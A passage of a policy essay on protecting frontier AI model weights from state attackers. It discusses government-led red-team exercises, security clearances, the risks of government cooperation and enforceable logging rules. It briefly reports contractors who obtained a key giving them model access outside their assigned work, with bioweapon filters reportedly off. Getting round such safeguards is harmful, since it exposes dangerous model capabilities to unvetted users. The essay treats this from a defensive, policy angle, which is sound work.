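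Outside warnings can also reveal problems that a good security team misses. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from a tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, but this access had been possible for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors did not take any model weights.

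Nevo goes further, proposing faster security clearances for key staff, so that officials can share secrets with them, and regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems. He also suggests that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems four times a year, using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. These exercises would test Larkfield's alarms against attacks more like a real state's than a private testing company could mount. They would not show whether another state was already inside unless the testers were also told to look for one. Nevo also wants the government to consider stockpiling critical AI components, which could shorten the wait if a developer suddenly needed a secure facility.

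Developers may be unable to achieve some protections without government help. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers may need classified contracts or new legal powers to vet staff well enough for SL5. Nevo points to the US nuclear industry as a precedent for such legal exceptions. Anthropic's explanation of its rewritten policy cites RAND's view that protecting weights against states will need help from national security agencies.

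Closer cooperation with the government would give a foreign state another way in, because a government that held developers' network maps and test results would itself be a target. US officials already suspect that hackers tied to China got into networks the CIA and FBI use. Larkfield could limit this risk by checking the government's lists of suspicious addresses on its own machines, without sending its logs anywhere.

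Governments could also remove the competitive reason to wait by requiring every developer to act. Anne Neuberger told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". California already fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company can limit its exposure by promising less. A law whose requirements applied only once models had dangerous capabilities would come too late for the measures needed now. A rule to keep logs from now on would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could ask for the sign-in records from a particular day two years earlier and check whether they exist.
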